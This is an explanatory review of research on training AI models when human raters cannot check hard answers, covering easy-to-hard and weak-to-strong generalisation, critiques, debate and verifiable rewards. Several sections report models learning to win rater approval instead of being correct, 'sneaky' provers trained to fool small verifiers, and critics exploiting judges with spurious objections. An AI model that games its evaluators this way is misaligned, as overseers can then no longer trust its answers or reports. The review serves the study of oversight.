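Raters are good at judging answers to many easy questions, so developers could collect feedback only on those and hope that the model applies what it learns to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. If it worked well enough, nobody would have to judge answers to the hard questions.

### Two lessons that fit the same feedback

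A model trained with feedback on easy questions might learn to give correct answers. This is plausible because the model has already learned a great deal in pretraining, so the feedback only needs to bring that knowledge out. But the model might instead learn to give whatever answer a rater would approve. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) calls the first outcome a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents as true, and the second a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. Christiano and colleagues introduced both terms in 2021.

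| Question | Correct answer | Answer most raters would approve |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | Paris |
| What is 12 × 12? | 144 | 144 |
| What is the opposite of "hot"? | Cold | Cold |
| Which American rock singer called Elvis had an actor for a father? | Perkins | Presley |

If developers train only on the top three questions, the rules "be correct" and "be approved" fit the feedback equally well, and a million more questions of that kind wouldn't separate them. The Elvis question would, but asking raters about it makes things worse, because most would approve the wrong answer, "Presley", and only the "be approved" rule fits that label.

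A few such labels can outweigh many good ones. Suppose raters label 1,000 answers and make ten predictable mistakes. A learner starts with even odds between the two rules and expects whichever rule is correct to match each label 95% of the time. Both rules match the 990 good labels, so those leave the odds unchanged. Each mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the approval rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19, so ten mistakes multiply them by 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion. Neural networks don't compare rules this neatly, but the calculation shows why feedback that is 99% accurate isn't necessarily safe.

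If the feedback on easy questions has no errors, how the model behaves on hard ones depends on which of the rules that fit the feedback is easiest to learn. Easy questions also teach the model little about when to abstain. If it knows the answer to every training question, "always answer" fits the feedback as well as "answer only if you know".

### Easy training questions and hard test questions

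The most encouraging results come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They taught open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia, and arithmetic word problems. They defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They put only eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, or used only 160 examples to fine-tune the model or to train a small classifier on its internal activity.

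Their measure compares three accuracies, all on hard questions:

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

Training on easy questions usually gave models 70% to 100% of the improvement in accuracy on hard questions that they got from training on hard questions. This share fell as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On college science questions, one model got 74% of the improvement when trained on eighth-grade examples and 57% when trained on third-grade ones.

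Ten third-grade examples can't teach a model college physics, so the models must already have had the knowledge. Hase and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which fits the selection hypothesis. They also found that trivial examples in the right format worked less well, so the models were picking up more than the format.

Easy questions can even be better for training than hard ones when labels contain errors. On the high-school and college questions, training on easy data with 10% of labels wrong gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data with 20% wrong. This supports spending raters' time on questions they can judge.

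These experiments can't show what happens beyond human knowledge, because the researchers needed questions with known answers. They warn that the results may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions. Some test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data. Even if none were, experts have written about college physics at length, so a model that had learned to say what a knowledgeable person would say could pass the test as easily as one that had learned to be correct.

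Results in chess were less encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models on the best first moves in easy puzzles. They measured difficulty by the puzzles' ratings, which reflect how well people do on them. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher, beyond their training range. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. The training moves were correct, so rater error can't explain the failure.

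### Reward models trained on easy mathematics

Judging a solution is often easier than finding one, so a reward model might carry over to hard problems better than the model that writes the answers. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, with labels for individual steps, and then used these models to score solutions at all levels. The training data contained no solutions or answers for levels 4 and 5.

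The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter language model solved before and after reinforcement learning with these rewards. On the hard training problems, the reward came only from the reward model.

| Source of the easy example solutions | Stage | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, steps labelled by people | Before | 28.2 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4 base model, steps labelled by people | After | 45.4 | 14.9 |
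| ChatGPT, steps labelled automatically | Before | 44.1 | 14.9 |
| ChatGPT, steps labelled automatically | After | 53.8 | 16.0 |

The test had 500 problems, about 262 of them hard, judging from the reported averages. The gains on hard problems in the two cases therefore amount to roughly seven and three problems, which could easily be chance. The gains on easy ones amount to about 41 and 23. The final model scored 34.0% overall, above the 33.0% of an earlier model that other researchers had trained on all five levels, but nearly all of the final model's improvement during reinforcement learning came from easy problems. When the team instead used a repeated form of DPO on problems of all levels, accuracy on the hard ones fell from 14.9% to 10.7%.

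The reward models were more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem, then used the reward model's scores to weight the votes for each answer. This beat a simple majority vote, and by more on the harder problems. In programming, they trained a reward model on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs. This raised the number of interview-level problems solved from 10 to 32 out of 300, and the number of competition problems solved from 0 to 3 out of 100. Choosing among solutions can't help when none of them is correct.

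Reward models can also be less accurate on problems that are harder than their training data or from other subjects. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that step-by-step reward models trained on GSM8K or MATH lose accuracy on problems as hard as those in AIME. One trained on mathematics generalised to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the reward model implicit in DPO relies more on superficial features of the wording than a separate reward model does, and tends to generalise worse even with the same training data.

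### Strong models trained by weak ones

Real feedback contains mistakes even on fairly easy questions. In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues studied what a capable model learns from a less capable teacher. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the student does better than its teacher, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

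PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. One of their experiments used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the teacher. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images. A stronger vision model trained on AlexNet's labels was right on 64.2%, and the same model trained on correct labels on 74.9%. The PGR is

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 = 41.5%

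The student beat its teacher, but more than half of the gap remained.

For their language experiments, they used base models from the GPT-4 family. Results with ordinary training varied widely by task:

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps between teacher and student |
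| Predicting which ChatGPT answers raters prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The bottom row matters most for RLHF because it covers the reward model. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for models far more capable than their raters. But the "correct" labels in this task were the raters' own choices, including any mistakes. The experiment can therefore show how much closer a student gets to human preferences than the small model that supervised it, but not whether the student would be right where the raters were wrong. The team also didn't use the reward model to train a language model.

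Better training methods raised PGR. One method rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward models, further pretraining on the conversations, without the raters' verdicts, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points.

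Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

The most direct test of the two rival lessons is in an appendix. The researchers made the weak teacher's opinion trivial to copy by adding it to each question, in words such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence method. When they instead gave a student labels with purely random errors, the student became much more accurate than the labels, as expected from the earlier comparison of random and systematic errors.

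A language model trained on human writing should be far better at predicting people's mistakes than a small neural network's mistakes. Experiments that use small models as teachers therefore probably make human supervision look more effective than it is. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that many of their tasks had probably appeared in some form in the pretraining text, which would make the students' knowledge easier to bring out.

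### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Most of the studies so far call a question hard if people find it hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on six public tests. They used a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a model and a question in place of two answers.

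Human measures of difficulty mostly predicted this scale poorly. The best was answer length on MATH, with a correlation of 0.56. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, found something similar on a set of sentence pairs. Sentence length and rare words barely predicted which examples three small models had trouble learning, but disagreement among human labellers did. Developers could use such disagreement as a warning, though it wouldn't reveal mistakes that all the raters share.

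Kordi and colleagues sorted each test into ten levels of difficulty and fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty widened, and accuracy sometimes dropped below that of the model before fine-tuning. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

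They argue that earlier studies overestimated transfer because their "hard" questions included many that models find easy. But their own set-up may underestimate it. The smallest test has 756 questions, or about 76 for each level, and the models went through their training questions five times. Training repeatedly on so few questions may have caused some of the damage. The hardest levels may also contain a large share of questions with faulty answer keys, since even a good model is marked wrong on those.

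The two kinds of result are compatible. Raters need help with questions that are hard for people, but some of those questions are easy for the model. Hase and colleagues' findings suggest that feedback on easy questions works fairly well for these, because the model only has to use what it already knows. Kordi and colleagues' findings are more relevant to questions that are also hard for the model, and they give much less reason for optimism.

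### Newer attempts

Reinforcement learning seems to carry over to harder questions better than imitation does, at least when the reward comes from known answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 small problems about graphs (networks of points and lines). Every method except plain supervised training improved results on larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning did best.

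But the gains run out as problems get harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from levels 1 and 2 improved results on level 3, but in one case accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained on easy problems failed to generalise to harder ones, while those trained on the hardest levels also did well on simple tasks. Training on easy problems can even narrow the range of problems a model is able to solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that it reduced the share of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts. Training on hard problems increased this share, though after long training the model began to forget easy ones.

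Weak-to-strong training has had mixed results too. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used small reward models to teach larger ones on one set of human preferences, then tested the students on other sets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. Students that seemed successful on the original set often did poorly on the others. The researchers then added a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's internal representations. In one case, this raised the student's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar set from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, but in another the student was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher.

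Their results also show a weakness of the PGR, which can take extreme values when the teacher is already almost as good as the ceiling. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5%, from a gain of 1.23 points divided by a gap of 0.08, and another had −1,315.4%. A PGR therefore means little without the accuracies used to calculate it.

In 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to look for better methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people reached a PGR of 23% in a week, using a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 97%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. But The Decoder reported in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the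 results "vanished in production". The agents could also check their ideas on an evaluation server, which depends on having correct answers and so couldn't be built for questions whose answers nobody knows.

Theory suggests that a poor teacher limits the student's calibration as well as its accuracy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on both and concludes that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated. It also warns against training too long on weak labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. Burns and colleagues had tried a simple version of this, keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about. It helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70 to 80% were.

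*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* addresses the two rival lessons by telling the model, during training, how good the oversight is, so the model can learn how approval changes as evaluators improve. In use, it asks the model for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would approve. This gives the model a reason to attribute a rater's mistakes to that rater. But no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so the model still has to extrapolate from the oversight it has seen.

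In 2023, Burns and colleagues suggested a more realistic test in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest models. A language model could have learned to predict a child's mistakes because they are human mistakes, and adults could check the results. Le and colleagues still used small language models as supervisors, as did Anthropic.

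## Giving raters help with answers they cannot check alone

When raters approve too many wrong answers, developers can help them judge better and leave the rest of RLHF unchanged. Researchers call this scalable oversight because they hope it will let people keep supervising models that know more than they do. The help has to raise the incentive for accuracy, a − f, the gap between raters' approval rates for right and wrong answers. In the earlier example, this was 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A helper that exposes half of the wrong answers raters would otherwise accept lowers f to 0.3 and doubles the incentive to 0.6.

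A helper that only makes raters more suspicious might lower both rates by 0.3, which leaves the incentive for accuracy unchanged. But for a question the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly, the reward for answering would fall from 0.66 to 0.36, below the 0.4 for declining. The model would then learn to decline such questions without becoming more accurate.

Better judgements must also lead to a more reliable language model after training. The reward model must learn from the improved labels, and the language model must then become more accurate instead of learning to make mistakes that the helper doesn't catch. Most studies measure only the raters' judgements.

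### Experts and written rubrics

The simplest help is to replace general raters with experts and give them written criteria, called a rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply is most dangerous.

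In interviews, the psychiatrists justified their scores with different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged, so a clearer rubric might not have made them agree. But the study is weak evidence about experts who judge facts, because it included only three psychiatrists and good therapy is partly a matter of values.

Programming is a better test. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and had other contractors review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, yet they found substantially fewer of the planted bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to short reviews, and also to reviewers' gaps in knowledge of particular software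 libraries.

The contractors also graded reviews, and they agreed with one another much more on whether a review mentioned a particular known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Specific questions like this make raters more consistent, but someone has to know about the bug already to write one.

### Labels for each step

Raters can also check an answer step by step and mark the first mistake. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They measured final answers and reasoning separately, because a model can get the right answer through wrong reasoning. One of their models worked out that a man uses 6 face masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and reached the correct total of 12 masks for two days.

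The difference mattered. A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model that had imitated worked solutions. But 19.8% of its right answers contained a wrong step, against 11.4% for the imitator. (Both figures are rough, because the people who checked the steps often disagreed.)

The team then had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions and trained a reward model on these labels. For comparison, they trained another reward model only on whether final answers were right, which a program can check. The table shows what reinforcement learning added to the model trained to imitate worked solutions. All figures are percentages. The last two columns give results when a reward model chose among 96 attempts at each problem.

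| Source of the reward | Wrong final answer, single attempt | Wrong final answer, chosen from 96 | Right answers with a wrong step, chosen from 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 41.1 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Final answer only | 35.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 31.2 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Reward model trained on people's step labels | 34.4 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

This is one of the few experiments that trains a model on the improved judgements, and the result is modest. Step labels made single attempts more accurate, but a reward model that used no raters did slightly better, perhaps because it had far more data. Most of the improvement in the last two columns came from choosing among attempts. Once a reward model was used to choose among attempts, further training made no clear difference to the reasoning.

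Uesato and colleagues also let the system abstain when the reward model's score was low. When it declined 30% of the problems, its error rate fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on those it answered. That works out to about 12 fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones per 100 problems.

OpenAI repeated the idea on a much larger scale. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates together. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60, but lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.06, so a single bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. They used this score to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and solved 78.2% of the test problems.

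To rule out memorised solutions, a further test used 234 questions from exams newer than the model's pretraining data, with 100 attempts at each. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

But the team deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing among samples shows that a reward model can recognise good solutions, but it does not make the model that writes them any more reliable, so a user who asks that model once gets no benefit. In RLHF, the model being trained also adapts to the reward model, including to its mistakes. Lightman's result is therefore strong evidence about how well a reward model can judge solutions, but little evidence about the effect of training on those judgements.

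In both projects the labellers had help that real raters would lack. DeepMind's labellers saw a full reference solution, and OpenAI's saw the correct final answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that developers can now produce step labels without people. They have a model continue from each step many times and count how often it reaches the reference answer, so they still need to know the answer. Step labels are also no use for a question like Kalai's birthday, because answering it involves no reasoning to inspect.

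### Written critiques

A model can instead read the answer and tell the rater what seems wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries of passages, including some summaries that people had deliberately written with a well-hidden flaw. Raters looked for faults either alone or with eight criticisms from a model, and read only as much of the passage as they thought they needed. They found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's criticisms.

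The share of labellers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 73% alone and 71% with help, but labellers made more criticisms when they had help. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Labellers with help also gave model-written summaries lower ratings, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. We can't say how much of that drop was justified without knowing how good the summaries were.

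McAleese and colleagues applied the method to ChatGPT's training data. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that quotes passages of a program and comments on them. Training a critic on human approval could make its criticism persuasive without making it accurate, so the contractors who rated the critiques had usually planted a bug in the code and so knew what a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

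One program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "safedir", so it checked whether the file's address began with that name. CriticGPT flagged that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass, a real security hole that a hurried rater could easily miss. It also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs, but the model invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. Critiques that made more points were more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's output produced fewer false alarms than the model alone and were about as thorough. McAleese and colleagues still consider the rate of false alarms high, and they don't know which balance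 between missed bugs and false alarms would be best for RLHF.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the flawless-rated answers they reviewed. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some reviewers may have believed a mistaken critique.

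In the experiment most relevant to hard questions, described in an appendix, critiques from an early version of the critic gave contractors no significant help. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, only one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The team had needed many attempts to get a single correct solution to such problems, and it suspects that a critic with one attempt couldn't find the faults in the incorrect ones. If so, a critic helps least on the problems the model most often gets wrong, unless it gets much more computing power than the team gave it.

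A critic may also recognise a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good summaries from flawed ones with how well they could name the flaws, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was smaller in larger models.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater, or judge, picks one. Each model is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that the judge only needs to follow the argument. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that Wen and colleagues used. Only the debaters could read the story. Software marked any quotation that appeared in the text, and the judges were told to trust only the marked quotations.

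The team compared debate to a single adviser, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The table shows the percentage of questions the judges answered correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

People who can read the stories get about 89% of such questions right, so debate closed nearly all of the gap. Judges were also more accurate when they were more confident. They were at least 75% confident in 65% of their answers, and 94% of those were right.

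Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges of debates more accurate, because the models' persuasiveness improved more when they were defending the right answer, but it made judges who heard a single adviser less accurate. Ordinary RLHF resembles the single adviser, since one model presents one answer and nobody argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with human advisers, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

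Khan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. Without them, a debater could make up a story in which its answer was right. If one model argued that Kalai was born on 15 June and another argued for 3 July, the judge would learn nothing unless one of them could quote a source.

The gains from debate mostly shrink when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had language models judge debates on nine tasks, including mathematics and graduate-level science. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine, but the adviser was easy to beat because it often argued for a wrong answer. When no text was hidden from the judges, they did little or no better with a debate than when they answered the question themselves.

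In another part of the study, the adviser chose which answer to defend. Judges were equally convinced whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one, so a and f were equal, and training on these judgements would not have rewarded the model for accuracy. When the adviser had an opponent, judges followed its right choices a little less often and its wrong choices much less often.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weak model judge a stronger model's answers. The strong model proposed solutions to programming problems or visual puzzles, a copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model decided whether each solution was correct. In three of five pairs of models, the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points without making it reject noticeably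 more right answers. In the other two pairs, the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked solutions far less often when it had the critic's opinion to read.

Human raters may be just as tempted to accept a critic's verdict without checking, though results from five pairs of language models can't establish how people behave. Elasky and colleagues also found that the first criticism provided almost all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

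### Training for answers that are easier to check

All these methods help the rater judge whatever the model writes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried instead to make the writing itself easier to check. They first trained a model on school mathematics with correctness as the only reward. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them, especially on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

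Their remedy is a game between a large model that writes solutions and a small one, the verifier, that estimates whether they are right. The large model earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the team trains a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far, so it learns from the wrong solutions that misled earlier verifiers.

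Over the rounds, the helpful solutions were correct more often and became easier for contractors to judge. By the end, contractors judged them as well as they had judged the untrained model's solutions, and many more of the solutions were correct. But the model was still less accurate than when it was rewarded only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax. They suggest avoiding it by letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate explanation for the reader.

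The sneaky solutions became harder for contractors to catch, although the team warns that this part of the study had design flaws. When the team trained a writer only to convince a verifier a thousandth of its size, the writer's accuracy could fall below 20%, and this kept happening until the fourth round. Verifiers a hundredth of the writer's size were much harder to fool. All of this training relies on an answer key, so developers would have to hope that the habit of writing clearly carries over to questions nobody can check.

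### Training on the improved judgements

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether helping the judge produces a more accurate model. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge in place of a human rater. In one version of the training, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a short criticism by the same model that wrote the solution. The model was rewarded for its criticism whenever the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

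Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. With a critic it peaked at 74.7%. Training on the right answers themselves reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. Two points is a small gain, but accuracy also stayed near its peak through many further steps of training. Kenton and colleagues consider this the more important result, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. With an even weaker judge the model learned to exploit it sooner, and an extra round in which the writer could reply to the criticism made up for that.

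The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrain it. They report that in a similar experiment with easier problems, Wells and colleagues (2026) saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

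Because the judge was a language model, the experiment can't show what would happen with people. McAleese and colleagues describe a test that could, which is to collect human labels with and without a critic, run RLHF on each set, and compare the code that the two models write. They found it too expensive, and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. But they note that it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases and add consistent ones of its own. Raters who all read the same critic will tend to miss the same bugs, and training on their labels would encourage a model to keep writing them.

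## Rewards from checkable answers instead of human judgement

Raters approve some wrong answers because they can't check them. With verifiable rewards, which developers use mainly in mathematics and programming, a program checks the answers instead. If poor feedback is why models trained with RLHF are unreliable on hard questions, accurate feedback should help a great deal. It does make models right more often, but mostly on problems they could already solve some of the time.

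### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. For most of the training, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program scored each one. A mathematics solution scored 1 if its final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise, while code was scored by the share of tests it passed.

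The training method then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success gets more weight. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. NVIDIA's team skipped such problems, along with those the model always solved.

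Training often skips very hard problems because all the sampled answers are wrong. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no training signal. In RLHF, by contrast, a reward model gives 16 wrong answers 16 different scores, so training continues and pushes the model towards the highest-scoring wrong answer.

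In the earlier calculation, a was the approval rate for right answers and f the approval rate for wrong ones. A perfect checker has a = 1 and f = 0, so the average reward for answering is p, the chance of being right, and a wrong answer gets no reward however persuasive it is. Saying "I don't know" also gets no reward, which is probably one reason reasoning models are worse at abstaining.

Real checkers make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls matching final answers simple but brittle, because a model may solve a problem and then write the answer in an unexpected form. Verifiable rewards remove human raters' false positives, but checkers still accept some bad work, such as a program with a bug that no test catches or a right number reached by faulty reasoning.

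### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers use two measures to find out what this training changes. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single answer is right, which is what matters to a user who asks once. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. These are the resulting scores, in per cent:

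| Attempts (k) | Base model, first problem | Base model, second problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 45 |
| 8 | 57 | 15 | 36 | 50 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 73 | 86 | 50 |
| 256 | 100 | 99 | 99.7 | 50 |

The trained model is far better for someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more problems if it gets enough attempts. A high pass@256 is of little practical use without a way to pick the right answer from 256 candidates. Researchers can still use it to test the selection hypothesis, because it shows which problems a model can solve at all.

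### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen and Llama models before and after training on verifiable rewards. The tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given only a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version did.

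In a separate run on competition mathematics, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. A base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the team checked this on only two problems.

When k is large, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by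 luck.

The team gave the base models no solved examples in the prompt, which would normally put them at a disadvantage, so a test biased in their favor doesn't explain their success at large k. The choice of training algorithm doesn't explain it either, because with each of six popular algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Training made the model much more dependable, but it still fell far short of solving every problem within its range on the first try.

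Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend that range. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, clearly beat its base model at every value of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training on verifiable rewards stays within the base model's limits, but they leave open whether much longer training could go beyond them.

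### Evidence that training adds new solutions

One objection is that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers with bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the reasoning is also correct. By this measure, training improved the results for every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning in most of the solutions they read by hand, which is hard to reconcile with this result, but they read solutions to only a few dozen problems.

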